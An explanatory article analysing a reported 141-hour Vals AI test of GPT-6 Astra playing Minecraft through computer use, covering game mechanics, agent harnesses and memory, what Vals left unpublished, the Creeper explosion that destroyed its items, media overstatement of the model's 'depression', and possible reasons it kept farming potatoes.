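# GPT-6 Astra's 141-hour Minecraft test

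## Minecraft, GPT-6 Astra and the company that ran the test

Minecraft is a video game in which the player explores, digs up and rebuilds a world of cubic blocks. It has no fixed story, but players treat killing its final boss, the Ender Dragon, as finishing the game. In September 2026 Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that goal and streamed the attempt live for 141 hours. Vals said Astra got further than any earlier AI system. Astra later spent hours farming potatoes after a Creeper, a monster that explodes, blew up the chest holding Astra's key items.

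### The route to the Ender Dragon

In survival mode, the ordinary way to play, the player starts with no items, 20 points of health and a hunger bar. Monsters appear in the dark. The game generates each world from a number called a seed, so in a new world with a random seed, the player doesn't know where anything is.

Tools come first. Wood makes a pickaxe that can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and an iron pickaxe can mine diamond. A diamond pickaxe can dig up obsidian, the black rock that forms where water meets lava. A rectangular frame of obsidian turns into a portal when the player lights it, and the portal leads to the Nether, a separate world of fire and lava. (Diamonds are a convenience here. A player with a bucket can pour the lava into place and cool it on the spot.)

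The player goes to the Nether for blaze rods. Blazes, the flying monsters that guard the Nether's fortresses, sometimes leave a rod when they die. Each rod breaks down into two portions of blaze powder. The player also needs ender pearls, which come from Endermen, tall creatures that teleport. An Enderman drops a pearl about half the time, according to *How To Make Eye of Ender in Minecraft?*, a player guide from Deltia's Gaming. The wiki article *Eye of Ender* lists the recipe for one Eye of Ender as one portion of powder and one pearl.

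Players use eyes to find a stronghold, an underground ruin, and to activate the portal inside it. An eye thrown in the Overworld (the normal world, where the game begins) flies toward the nearest stronghold and may break in the process. Throws from two different places give two lines, and the stronghold lies near where they cross. The portal has twelve sockets, and each needs an eye. According to the Minecraft Wiki, each socket has a one in ten chance of already holding one, so the average portal needs about eleven more. Making twelve eyes takes six blaze rods and twelve pearls, which means killing about 24 Endermen if each has an even chance of dropping a pearl. Up to 64 eyes stack in one slot of a bag or chest, so a player can lose all of them at once.

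The finished portal leads to the End, an island over a void, where the dragon lives. Ten crystals on obsidian pillars keep healing it. Players usually destroy the crystals first, then attack the dragon when it lands. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) divides the route into thirteen steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. It cites a median of 45 hours for human players to finish the game, while the speedrun record on a random seed is under seven minutes. So most of those 45 hours go into learning, searching and recovering from mistakes.

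### Deaths, explosions and lost items

In Minecraft, sleeping in a bed sets the place where a player returns after dying. If the bed is later removed or blocked, the player returns to the world's default starting place, according to the Minecraft Wiki. That place can be a long walk from everything the player has built.

When a player dies, carried items normally fall to the ground at the place of death and vanish after five minutes. According to the gaming site Sportskeeda, the timer runs only while the game has that part of the world loaded, which in practice means while a player is nearby. A player who dies far from home may therefore have more than five minutes in total to recover the items, but the timer resumes on the way back. A setting called keepInventory, off by default, lets the player keep all carried items and experience points, though health and hunger still reset, according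 to the Minecraft Wiki's *Game rule* page.

Items in a chest don't expire, so with keepInventory off, a careful player leaves valuables in one before doing anything dangerous. With keepInventory on, valuables are safer with the player, who keeps everything after dying. The setting doesn't protect chests, which explosions can break.

According to the wiki article *Creeper*, a Creeper chases any player within 16 blocks, making no sound except footsteps, and stops when it gets within three blocks. Then it hisses, flashes and swells, and after 1.5 seconds it explodes. The player can prevent the explosion by killing the Creeper in time, getting about seven blocks away or breaking its line of sight. A shield blocks the damage completely. Creepers appear only in complete darkness, so torches around a base keep new ones from appearing there, but others can still walk in.

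The blast destroys nearby blocks. Some drop as items and others disappear, more or less at random, with the odds depending on their distance from the centre. Containers spill their contents when they break, and *Item (entity)*, another wiki article, lists them among the common sources of loose items. The spilled items last the usual five minutes unless something else destroys them first. Faldor and colleagues describe a fireball from a Ghast, a floating Nether monster, wiping out a pile of dropped items. A player who survives the blast and is nearby can pick up the chest's contents, but one who dies in it has to get back from the respawn point in time. Turning off the mobGriefing setting, which is on by default, stops Creepers from breaking blocks at all.

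The amount of damage these do depends on the difficulty level. The table below gives the damage in health points. A player has 20 health points, and the Creeper column assumes the player is right next to the explosion.

| Difficulty | Damage from monsters | Creeper blast | Starvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful | None | None | Hunger never falls |
| Easy | Half of Normal, plus 1 | 22.5 | Stops at 10 health |
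| Normal | Standard | 43 | Stops at 1 health |
| Hard | One and a half times Normal | 64.5 | Can kill |

Even on Easy, a Creeper at close range kills a player at full health who has no armour or shield. Hunger can kill a player only on Hard, although on Normal it can leave them one hit from death. On Peaceful, players normally can't reach the dragon, because Blazes don't appear and so there are no blaze rods for crafting Eyes of Ender. The exception is a portal that generates with all twelve sockets already full, at odds of one in a trillion. New worlds are set to Normal by default.

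### How an AI model plays a game

A language model on its own takes in text and images and produces text. To play Minecraft, it has to work as an agent, acting repeatedly toward a goal and receiving the result of each action before choosing the next. Software called a harness makes this possible by sending the model its observations, carrying out the actions it chooses and storing its notes.

The harness also has to deal with a limit on memory. The amount of text and imagery a model can take into account at once is called its context window, which developers measure in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI has tested Astra's recall on inputs of up to a million tokens, the length of several long novels. If a screenshot takes up a thousand tokens, a thousand screenshots would add up to a million, and a game that lasts for days needs many more.

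The standard remedy is compaction, in which a summary replaces the older part of the session when the window fills and the agent carries on from there. OpenAI acknowledges in its launch announcement for the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, that each compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. In Minecraft, the missing detail might be the location of a chest or the reason the agent was gathering food. The usual backup is for the agent to write notes and reread them later, so the information doesn't have to survive repeated summaries. This helps only if the agent records the right information and goes back to read it. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental version of this in Codex, its coding tool, where the model keeps notes from one context window to the next and can search earlier windows for anything it didn't write down. Faldor and colleagues told their agents to save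 work in progress and next steps before a compaction could erase them.

The harness can make a large difference to what the same model achieves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a test of Astra with two harnesses in unfamiliar game-like environments. Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that let it carry forward notes of its own choosing, and 99.9% with one that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and used compaction.

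The most demanding way for an agent to control its character is computer use, in which it receives images of the screen and sends back key presses and mouse movements. It sees roughly what a person sees, so it has to judge from a flat picture how far away a ledge is and whether a green shape in the grass is a bush or a Creeper. It also has to turn the camera and aim by moving the mouse. It can get exact coordinates by opening Minecraft's debug screen and reading the numbers, but it can't see ore behind a rock face, and it can't hear a Creeper's hiss if the harness passes on only images.

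A developer can spare the agent most of this by writing high-level tools for it. Each tool bundles many small actions into a single command, such as crafting an item or walking to a place. The agent picks a tool and reads the result. One project that Faldor and colleagues mention gave its agent 37 such tools. The agent no longer has to aim or steer, so some of the skill in its play belongs to whoever wrote the tools. That share varies with the tools and is hard to judge without reading them.

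The remaining option is programming access, usually through Mineflayer, an open-source JavaScript library. The agent writes a short program, for example to walk to certain coordinates and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, and gets back text describing its position, its health, and what it found or what went wrong. Mineflayer has no built-in strategy for playing, so the agent must still make its own plan. But it reports the exact position of surrounding blocks and creatures, including blocks behind solid rock, and the dragon's internal state, which no human player can see. A plugin finds paths around obstacles. Faldor and colleagues, who used this method, say that playing from the screen with keyboard and mouse remains much harder.

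These methods also differ in how quickly an agent can react. Minecraft keeps running while a player thinks, unless the harness pauses it. A Creeper's fuse lasts 1.5 seconds, so a model that needs several seconds to respond to a screenshot will often see the flash only after the explosion. An agent with programming access is also slow (in the DeepMind run, each character had a program running only about 40% of the time), but it can leave code running that reacts without it. Those agents wrote a background loop to keep a character afloat in water, for example. An agent with only a keyboard and mouse has to notice the water and press the key to swim.

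### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, first to a limited set of organizations and then, over the following days, to paying ChatGPT users and developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Developers pay $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on release day, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Anthropic's competing Claude Fable models had the same price, and that Astra still trailed Fable on a broad index of AI ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

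The part of the launch most relevant to Minecraft is computer use, which OpenAI presented as one of Astra's main strengths. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. These scores include partial credit and cover only the tasks that work without an internet connection. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%, closer to Astra than Sol was. The improvement over Sol was larger on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right spot in a screenshot. The score there rose from 76.9% to 92.7%.

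These are good reasons to expect Astra to handle menus, inventories and crafting screens well. They are weaker reasons to expect it to do well at the rest of the game, because a form on a screen doesn't change while the model thinks, and the 141-hour test lasted more than 200 times as long as the average OSWorld task.

### Vals AI

Minecraft is an odd subject for Vals AI, which usually tests whether models can do the work of lawyers, bankers, engineers and doctors. Rayan Krishnan and Langston Nashold, who both studied computer science at Stanford, founded the company, which describes itself as "the independent evaluator of artificial intelligence". Vals writes its tasks with experts in each field and keeps the test questions private so that they can't leak into models' training data. It also tests agents on longer jobs, including computer use.

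In August 2026, a few weeks before the Minecraft run, Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* that Vals had raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million. The venture capital firm a16z led the round, and 8VC, Bloomberg Beta, HRT Ventures and Next Ladder Ventures also invested. Krishnan also reported that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025. Part of Vals's business is licensing private sets of tasks to companies that want to run their own checks.

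a16z's *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the company's role to that of the credit rating agencies Moody's and S&P. The comparison may be more apt than a16z intended, since the firms those agencies rate also pay them. 8VC's *Announcing Our Investment in Vals* describes AI labs as users of the company's infrastructure, alongside businesses that buy AI. That doesn't make Vals's results wrong, but this "independent" company has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the labs and an interest in being noticed.

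When Vals compares models directly, it runs them through a fixed harness so that differences in scores reflect the models. It publishes a standard error with each benchmark score. When it repeats a whole benchmark, currently three times per model, it calculates the standard error as s/√R, where R is the number of runs and s is the standard deviation of their scores. Calculating s requires dividing by R − 1, which is zero for a single run such as Astra's 141 hours in Minecraft, so this method can't produce an error bar for that test.

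## How the test was run and how far Astra got

Vals had Astra try to defeat the Ender Dragon through ordinary computer use. Vals says Astra had no tools made for Minecraft and no direct software connection to the game. Vals streamed the attempt live on Twitch, where thousands of people watched. OpenAI didn't design the test, according to *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *GPT-6 Astra a dat dovadă de „frustrare extremă”*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, says the test was meant to show how well a model can operate a computer and make its own decisions over very long periods.

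Some of Astra's mistakes fit Vals's description of the setup. The gaming site Beebom quotes notes from late in the run in which Astra reminded itself that a tall green thing had been sugar cane, not a Creeper, and told itself not to chase "dark pink pixels", which were pigs. Astra was very probably working from the picture, because an agent with programming access gets the name of each block and animal from Mineflayer and would hardly need such notes.

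### What Vals has not published

Vals's posts about the run leave out most of what someone would need to repeat it, including the prompt, the harness, the world seed and the difficulty level. They also don't give the cost. It's unclear whether anyone at Vals stepped in during the run, or whether the game paused while Astra was thinking.

The harness is probably the most serious gap, because Astra's results in Minecraft depend partly on its memory system and Vals hasn't described the one it used. Su, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents*, gave Astra the same goal of killing the dragon, varied its memory system, and scored each attempt out of 24 milestones. Astra averaged 6.3 without lasting memory, 11.0 with a searchable text log, and 12.7 with an archive of old screen images that it could reopen. The researchers' own system combined stored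 images with a searchable index, notes and small programs that Astra wrote for reuse. With it, Astra reached 16 in each of the three worlds they tried. When they removed the stored images from that system, the average fell to 9.7.

Su and colleagues also mention an experiment, posted online at about the same time, in which Astra ran at maximum reasoning effort (the setting for how much a model thinks before it acts) and failed to kill the dragon. They don't name the experiment, but it may well be Vals's run.

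A few of the game settings can be inferred from what happened. The difficulty can't have been Peaceful, since Astra met Blazes and a Creeper. The Creeper's explosion broke a chest, so mobGriefing was on. Crónica's *La IA se “deprimió” y se volvió paranoica jugando Minecraft* (2026) reports in Spanish that Astra later told itself to carry critical items "with keepInventory". This suggests that keepInventory was on too, though Astra's note could be a mistake. If the setting was on, dying in the Nether meant little more for Astra than having to walk back, and the expedition was much safer than it would be for a player on default settings.

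Mediafax reports only that the test ran without *permanent* human intervention, so someone may have restarted a crashed game or given the odd hint. Viewers urged Astra to speed up, but it isn't known whether their messages reached it.

How much Minecraft Astra played in 141 hours depends on whether the game paused while it was thinking. In the same month, a hobbyist, CozyBlaze, had Astra finish the puzzle game Portal with a harness that paused the game during thinking and supplied the player's coordinates along with screenshots. That run lasted almost 24 hours but contained only about two hours of play, according to tbreak. (CozyBlaze declined to call it a benchmark, Notebookcheck reports.) At that ratio, 141 hours would contain about 12 hours of Minecraft. The runs by Su and colleagues were slower, taking up to 14 hours to get through 36,000 steps of a twentieth of a second each, or half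 an hour of game time. At the slowest pace, Vals's run would contain about five hours of play. If Vals never paused the game, Astra had more than three times the 45 hours that a typical human needs to finish.

The cost can also be guessed from CozyBlaze's run, which used 3,336 tool calls and cost $571.18, or roughly $24 an hour. At that rate, 141 hours would cost about $3,400. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. When Su and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on the dragon task, single runs of equal game length cost from $108 to $969, depending on the memory system.

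### Dates and length

Most reports, including Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* and Infobae's *GPT-6 Astra supera a otras IA en Minecraft* (2026), give the test's length as 141 hours. The Ukrainian news site 24 Канал, which cites the gaming site IGN, and the Hungarian gaming magazine PCGURU's *Ráeresztették a GPT-6 Astrát a Minecraftra* (2026) give it as 21 hours.

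The run very likely lasted 141 hours rather than 21. The outlets that repeat the longer figure all drew on the same few posts, so their number is weak evidence. But 141 hours is five days and 21 hours, so the shorter figure could come from someone dropping the days. IT之家 also writes that Astra had spent over a hundred hours gathering the items it lost. If that's correct, the run can't have lasted only 21 hours, and the explosion happened in the last 41 hours of the test. Vals doesn't seem to have said in which hour it happened.

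Beebom says the test took place after Minecraft's developer, Mojang, released the Wilderness Bound update on September 15, 2026. That can't be right, because Vals posted about the outcome that same day and Tom's Hardware covered it the next. A 141-hour run starting on September 15 would have ended on the evening of September 20 at the earliest.

Astra must have started by the early hours of September 10, 141 hours before the end of September 15. It probably didn't start before September 3, when OpenAI released the model. Vals could have had access earlier, but a public stream of an unreleased model would have been news in itself. That leaves a window of about a week for the start, so Astra was presumably playing a version of Minecraft from before the update.

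### Blaze rods and ender pearls

Vals's summary of Astra's progress begins in the Nether, where Astra set up what Vals called a semi-automatic blaze farm. By then Astra must have made tools, built or found a portal, lit it, and located a fortress, because Blazes appear only in fortresses.

Such a farm lets players kill Blazes without searching for them or fighting them in the open. Players build it around a spawner, a cage-like block in the fortress that produces Blazes whenever a player is within 16 blocks. Every 10 to 40 seconds it can add up to four more, until about six are nearby. An open platform is dangerous because the Blazes throw fireballs from the air, so the player walls in the spawner to confine them and leaves a gap just big enough to hit them through. In more elaborate farms, the shape of the room also brings the Blazes down to the gap.

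The farm is only semi-automatic because the player still has to do the killing. A Blaze drops a rod only if a player or a player's tame wolf helped kill it. Vals hasn't described Astra's design, so the farm could be anything from a well-planned trap to a few rows of stone around a spawner. Mediafax reports several installations that gathered resources automatically, but Vals mentions only this one.

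Astra collected six blaze rods. A Blaze killed with an ordinary sword drops a rod about half the time, so this would take around twelve kills. Even spotting a Blaze is hard for an agent that sees only the screen, because Blazes look a lot like the fire around them. Su and colleagues reproduce a program that finds Blazes in an image by separating the yellow of their rods from the orange of flames, then aims and swings. They found that none of the models they tested killed a Blaze or an Enderman without programs of this kind. Astra killed both in Vals's run, either with far more time to practise or with help from a harness that Vals hasn't described.

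Six rods are exactly enough to make twelve eyes, one for each socket of the portal. Astra may have worked backwards from the sockets and left when it had enough rods, which would be decent planning, or the number may be a coincidence.

Next, Astra found a warped forest, a region of the Nether overgrown with blue-green fungus. Experienced players go there for pearls because Endermen are common and almost nothing else attacks. An Enderman normally leaves players alone until one looks it in the face by pointing the crosshair at its head. It then charges, teleporting as it approaches. Astra killed more than six Endermen and got three pearls, slightly below the usual rate of one pearl for every two kills.

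Astra took the rods and pearls back to its camp and put them in a chest, where a Creeper later destroyed them. The camp was almost certainly in the Overworld, because Astra had a bed there as its respawn point, and beds explode in the Nether when a player tries to sleep in them. So Astra had also brought everything it had collected back through the portal, a stage of the trip where human players often die.

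### What was still missing

The six rods covered all twelve eyes, but the three pearls were enough for only three.

The number of empty sockets varies from world to world. Each of the twelve sockets has a one in ten chance of already being filled, so the probability that *k* are empty is C(12, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(12 − *k*), where C(12, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sockets out of twelve. With *k* empty sockets, Astra would lack *k* − 3 pearls. At one pearl for every two Endermen, it would have to kill 2(*k* − 3) more Endermen on average.

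| Empty sockets | Probability | Pearls still missing | Endermen still to kill, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 9 | 18 |
| 11 | 38% | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 23% | 7 | 14 |
| 9 or fewer | 11% | 6 or fewer | 12 or fewer |

On average, a portal has 10.8 empty sockets, which leaves 7.8 pearls still to collect and about 16 more Endermen to kill. With luck in the drops and sockets, the number of kills could easily be as low as 11, and with bad luck as high as 20. Three eyes would have been enough to open the portal in roughly one in six million worlds.

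Astra would also have needed eyes to find the stronghold. A thrown eye breaks one time in five, so a search with five throws uses up one eye on average, and replacing it means killing another two Endermen. That brings the estimate to about 18 Endermen, up to three times as many as Astra had killed. Replacing a broken eye also takes blaze powder, so if all twelve sockets were empty and a single eye broke, Astra would have had to go back for another blaze rod.

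Piglins, the pig-like inhabitants of the Nether, sometimes trade pearls for gold, and a sword with the Looting enchantment makes Endermen drop more. But on the route Astra was taking, it had a little over a quarter of the pearls it could expect to need. It's hard to estimate how many hours the rest would have taken without knowing how long the first three took.

After getting the pearls, Astra would have needed to find a stronghold. In Java Edition, the original version for computers, the nearest ones are between 1,280 and 2,816 blocks from the centre of the world. A person who knew the way could walk that in five to eleven minutes, but Astra would have had to throw eyes of ender to find the direction, dig down and search a maze of corridors for the portal room. Then it would have faced the dragon, and Vals hasn't listed the armour and weapons it had for that fight.

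### Astra's place on a 24-milestone list

Su and colleagues based their scores on a list that goes from getting the first piece of wood to killing the dragon. We can use it to roughly place Vals's run, although Vals didn't use it and several entries involve guesswork.

| Milestones | What the player has to do | Astra in Vals's run, before the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Get from the first log to an iron pickaxe | Almost certainly done |
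| 10–13 | Mine diamond ore, pick up a diamond, craft a diamond pickaxe and sword | Unknown |
| 14–15 | Mine obsidian, craft flint and steel | Likely, but a player can reach the Nether without either |
| 16 | Pick up netherrack, the Nether's common rock | Almost certainly done |
| 17–18 | Kill a Blaze, pick up a blaze rod | Done |
| 19–20 | Kill an Enderman, pick up an ender pearl | Done |
| 21–22 | Craft blaze powder and an Eye of Ender | Unknown, but Astra had the ingredients |
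| 23–24 | Pick up End stone, kill the dragon | Not done |

The furthest milestone Vals reported is number 20, the ender pearl. Astra could have reached number 22 in a few seconds by crafting a single eye of ender. Its total could be lower than 20, because milestones count in any order and a player can skip some. If Astra skipped diamonds, poured its portal from lava and lit it without flint and steel, the total would be 14.

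Astra's score of 20 out of 24 makes it seem closer to the end than it was. One pearl counts the same as twelve, and finding the stronghold is not on the list of milestones. Nearly everything in the calculation above falls between milestones 22 and 23.

The best runs by Su and colleagues ended at milestone 16, just inside the Nether, but this doesn't mean that Vals had the better harness. Su and colleagues' agents had it easier in some respects, because they received the character's exact position, health and inventory as text every turn and could use ready-made commands, such as walking to a set of coordinates. But when they died, they lost their inventory and everything they had built, and each run lasted only half an hour of game time. Even at the slowest pace estimated above, Astra had about ten times as long in Vals's run.

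## The Creeper explosion and the hours of potato farming

According to Mediafax, a Creeper blew up Astra's bed and the chest next to it, which held Astra's valuables. Vals posted a clip of the explosion and wrote that Astra discovered the loss later, "on a coincidentally rainy day". Astra then spent several hours doing almost nothing but farming potatoes, while viewers complained about the pace. The run ended before Astra reached the dragon.

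Nearly all of this comes from a short thread that Vals posted on X on September 15. PC Format's *GPT-6 Astra grał w Minecrafta* (2026) and PCGURU together reproduce three of the posts. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, and these three went up within two seconds of one another, so Vals had written the thread beforehand, as a summary of the run. The thread is more a selection of highlights than a log, and it leaves out some of the most important times.

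### Five minutes to save the items

One of those is the delay between the explosion and Astra's discovery. The blaze rods and pearls probably spilled out of the broken chest rather than being destroyed by the Creeper, which would have given Astra the usual five minutes to pick them up. A full day and night in Minecraft take 20 minutes, so if the rainy day was a later day in the game, the items had very likely vanished by then.

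Five minutes is also short for an agent that thinks slowly. *Jeden Creeper wystarczył, by zatrzymać GPT-6 Astra* (Petryszyn, 2026) gives a Polish translation of a note in which Astra wrote that 15 seconds of thinking "killed us". Thinking can only be fatal if the game keeps running, so the note is good evidence that Vals didn't pause the game while Astra was thinking, or at least not always, and that Astra had close to 141 full hours of play. At 15 seconds a turn, it would have had about 20 turns to save its items.

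### Did Astra die?

Tom's Hardware opens its report with Astra farming potatoes after "dying and losing all of its gear" to the Creeper. The Bulgarian news site 24 Chasa repeats this, citing Tom's Hardware. But when Tom's Hardware goes through the events in order, it describes only the destruction of the chest and the bed. Vals doesn't mention a death in its posts about the explosion either.

Astra may nevertheless have died in the explosion. Creepers explode only when a player is close, so Astra was almost certainly at the camp at the time. On Normal difficulty, a player standing *d* blocks from the centre with nothing in between takes roughly 21(*i*² + *i*) + 1 points of damage, where *i* = 1 − *d*/6. At three blocks, the damage is just under 17 points. A player with all 20 health points and no armour would die within about two and a half blocks of the centre. On Hard, the explosion would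 also kill that player at three blocks.

The late discovery makes it slightly more likely that Astra died in the explosion than that it survived. If it died, it would have reappeared at the world's default starting place, because its bed was gone, and found the crater only after walking back. If it survived, it didn't notice a hole a few steps away where its chest had been, which is possible given that it had trouble telling plants from monsters. The note about 15 seconds of thinking suggests that Astra died at some point in the run, but Vals didn't connect it to this explosion.

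The clip might resolve this, but none of these news reports describes what happens to Astra in it or cites a recording of the whole stream. Twitch normally deletes past broadcasts within about two months unless the channel saves them, so the full recording may no longer exist. Vals's posts support the loss of a chest and a bed, but the death that Tom's Hardware reports is a plausible guess.

### The keepInventory note

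Even if Astra did die, it probably didn't lose its gear that way. After discovering the loss, it wrote itself a note to "ALWAYS CARRY CRITICAL ITEMS with keepInventory" and never use an unguarded chest again. (Several spaces are missing from the note as Beebom prints it.) If keepInventory was on, Astra would have kept everything it was carrying when it died, and the explosion could only have destroyed what was in the chest.

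The note is the only evidence that the setting was on, but it's decent evidence. Minecraft doesn't display the setting during normal play, so Astra must have got the idea elsewhere. Vals may have mentioned it in the prompt, or Astra may have died earlier and kept its items. It's less likely that the note was a reminder to turn the setting on, which a player can do with a command if the world allows cheats. Astra could also have been wrong.

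If Astra was right, its valuables would have been safer in its inventory than in the chest. Carrying the rods and pearls would have taken up just two of the 36 slots there. (There is also a safer container, the ender chest, whose contents survive even if something destroys the chest. Making one takes eight blocks of obsidian and an Eye of Ender.)

So Astra drew the right lesson for the world it was probably in. The rule would be poor advice on default settings, where a player who carries everything they own and falls into lava in the Nether loses all of it.

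### Was Astra back at zero?

Tom's Hardware writes that losing the bed wiped out the respawn point, "effectively resetting your game progress to zero". PC Format also says the Creeper erased all of Astra's progress. Crónica says it erased most of the progress, and Mediafax says an important part of it. These last two accounts are closer to the truth, because losing a bed changes where a player returns after dying but doesn't undo anything the player has built or found.

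| What Astra had | After the explosion | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Six blaze rods | Gone | About 12 Blazes |
| Three ender pearls | Gone | About 6 Endermen |
| Other items in the chest | Gone, but Vals hasn't listed them | Unknown |
| Bed and respawn point | Gone | Three wool and three planks |
| Items Astra was carrying | Still there, if Astra survived or keepInventory was on | None |
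| Portal to the Nether | Obsidian frame still standing | At most, lighting it again |
| Blaze farm | Still standing | None |
| Routes to the fortress and the warped forest | Unchanged | None, if Astra could find them again |

The Creeper almost certainly didn't blow up the blaze farm, although PC Format says it sneaked onto "the farm". The blaze farm was in the Nether, where Creepers don't appear, and Petryszyn places the explosion at Astra's base.

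Because the farm survived, the rods were fairly easy to replace. At a spawner's normal rate, the dozen Blazes that Astra needed could appear within a few minutes. Replacing the pearls required another trip to a forest Astra had already found. A practised player with decent equipment could probably have replaced both in about an hour. Astra would have needed longer, but far less than the hundred-odd hours that IT之家 gives for gathering them the first time, since much of that time must have gone into making tools, exploring and building.

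The estimate depends on what else was in the chest. In the same note as the 15 seconds of thinking, Astra complained that its last tool had broken. Petryszyn's wording suggests that Astra had the wrong item selected or a mouse button in the wrong position. If the chest held its spare tools and armour, Astra might have had to go back to wood and stone before it could safely fight Blazes again. In that case, "zero" might be about right for equipment, but Astra would still have had a portal, a farm and a partly explored world. Vals hasn't said whether Astra had written down where those places were.

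### Several hours of potatoes

Potatoes are among the easier foods to produce in Minecraft. The player tills some soil near water, plants a potato in each block and waits for them to ripen, which takes roughly half an hour in good conditions. Each plant then yields at least two potatoes. A baked potato restores five of the 20 points on the hunger bar, so one harvest from 20 plants can fill an empty bar ten times. Vals hasn't described the size of Astra's plot or how many potatoes it collected. But several hours allows a handful of harvests, and even a small plot would have produced far more food than one character needs for a trip to the Nether.

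Vals wrote that Astra "appeared defeated" and did "essentially nothing" else during those hours. 24 Канал's *ШІ-модель GPT-6 Astra зіграла в Minecraft і впала у депресію* ("AI model GPT-6 Astra played Minecraft and fell into depression") goes further, saying that Astra pointedly refused to continue the game. The notes that Vals published contain no refusal. Astra may have stopped pursuing the dragon for more ordinary reasons, such as losing track of what the food was for.

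It's also unclear how much of the remaining time Astra spent farming potatoes. If IT之家's figure of a hundred hours is right, Astra had at most 41 hours left after the explosion. "Several hours" would normally mean well under half of that, and Vals hasn't said what Astra did with the rest.

The other notes in the thread are mostly short corrections. Vals presented one of them as a sign that Astra had become paranoid about Creepers: "GREEN tall thing ahead was SUGARCANE, NOT creeper!" Sugar cane grows only beside water, and potatoes grow best near it, so Astra may have seen plenty of sugar cane while farming. It was also reasonable to check, since a Creeper had already destroyed a hundred hours of Astra's work.

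Vals presented other notes as Astra being hard on itself. In one, Astra warned itself not to "waste another night chasing dark pink pixels", meaning pigs, which it probably wanted for food. The mention of a night may be another trace of the explosion, because a player without a bed can't sleep until morning. In another, Astra noted that it could "screw up and drop things". This may have been a practical reminder, since Astra was playing with a keyboard and Minecraft has a key that throws the held item on the ground.

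Vals chose these few lines from a 141-hour run, presumably because they were funny, and didn't say when each was written, so some may date from before the explosion. According to Beebom, Astra repeated the keepInventory rule over and over. Agents that keep notes often copy important rules forward so that they don't lose them, so the repetition isn't necessarily a sign of brooding.

Petryszyn says the run ended because the planned time was up and Astra was stuck. The first reason is a little odd, because few people would plan a run of 141 hours, three hours short of six days. Vals may have stopped the run when it became clear that Astra wasn't making progress.

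### From "defeated" to traumatised

The emotional language started with Vals, which wrote that Astra "appeared" defeated and "seemed" to become paranoid. As the story spread, many outlets dropped the hedges and used stronger words. On September 16, the day after the thread, Tom's Hardware put "defeated" in quotation marks in its headline, while PC Format wrote that Astra fell into frustration. By the next day, PCGURU's headline used the phrase "deep depression". GRYOnline.pl's *Minecraft przyprawił GPT-6 Astra o głęboki kryzys* described a deep crisis, and Crónica described an existential one. Webtekno's *Creeper Yüzünden Travma Geçirdi* said that Astra was traumatized and planted potatoes to console itself.

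24 Канал made the strongest claim, writing that researchers had noticed signs of post-traumatic stress. It named no researchers and cited the sugar cane note as evidence. PCGURU contradicted its own headline in the text, saying that Astra hadn't really become depressed or traumatised. Mediafax also said there was no evidence that Astra felt fear or anxiety.

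## Why Astra may have stopped pursuing its goal

Tom's Hardware described the potato farming as "a distinctly human lapse in motivation". IT之家 writes that researchers, whom it doesn't name, are still debating whether Astra was simulating an emotion or whether its "objective function" degraded after negative feedback. The feedback explanation can't be right as stated, because models learn from feedback while a developer trains them, and there's no sign that OpenAI was training Astra during the stream. Astra was working from the screen, its notes and the summary of the run so far, and those are what changed after the explosion.

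There are at least four possible explanations for why Astra spent several hours farming potatoes. It may have been restarting sensibly, it may have lost track of its goal of defeating the dragon, it may have been imitating human players, or an internal state resembling discouragement may have influenced its choices. More than one of these could be true. The most likely explanation is probably that Astra started farming because it needed food, and then nothing in its memory prompted it to stop.

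### Astra may have needed the food

A player who has lost their equipment has good reason to secure food first. In Minecraft, health regenerates only while the hunger bar is nearly full, and Blazes do a lot of damage. Potatoes also suit an agent that plays slowly from screen images, because they don't move. This explanation fits well with Astra's note about wasting a night on "dark pink pixels". If Astra had been trying and failing to hunt pigs, a crop was the obvious alternative.

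The hours Astra spent growing potatoes seem more reasonable given its pace. One of its notes put a turn at 15 seconds, which is 240 turns an hour. If planting a potato takes three turns and harvesting it takes another three, a plot of 20 plants needs 120 turns, or half an hour of work on top of the growing time. Several hours would then give only a few harvests. If Astra had no furnace, each harvest also restored much less hunger, because a raw potato restores one hunger point and a baked one restores five. Forty raw potatoes would fill an empty hunger bar twice.

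Even so, two full bars are enough to start collecting the rest of the equipment. While the potatoes grew, Astra could have gathered wool for a bed and any new tools and armour it needed. Vals says it did essentially nothing but farm potatoes. If keepInventory was on, food mattered even less, because after dying Astra would have respawned with a full hunger bar and all its items.

A sensible restart would also have ended once Astra had enough food, but Petryszyn describes Astra as stuck when the run finished. The need for food is therefore a much better explanation for why Astra planted potatoes than for why it kept going.

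### Astra may have lost track of the dragon

At a thousand tokens per screenshot and 15 seconds a turn, Astra's screenshots alone would have filled a million-token context window about every four hours, or about 34 times during the run. This is a rough guess, because Vals's harness may have discarded old images or compacted the context much earlier. But by the time of the explosion, Astra was probably working from summaries of earlier summaries. If one of these described the farm in detail and barely mentioned the dragon, Astra would have continued farming potatoes instead of pursuing the dragon.

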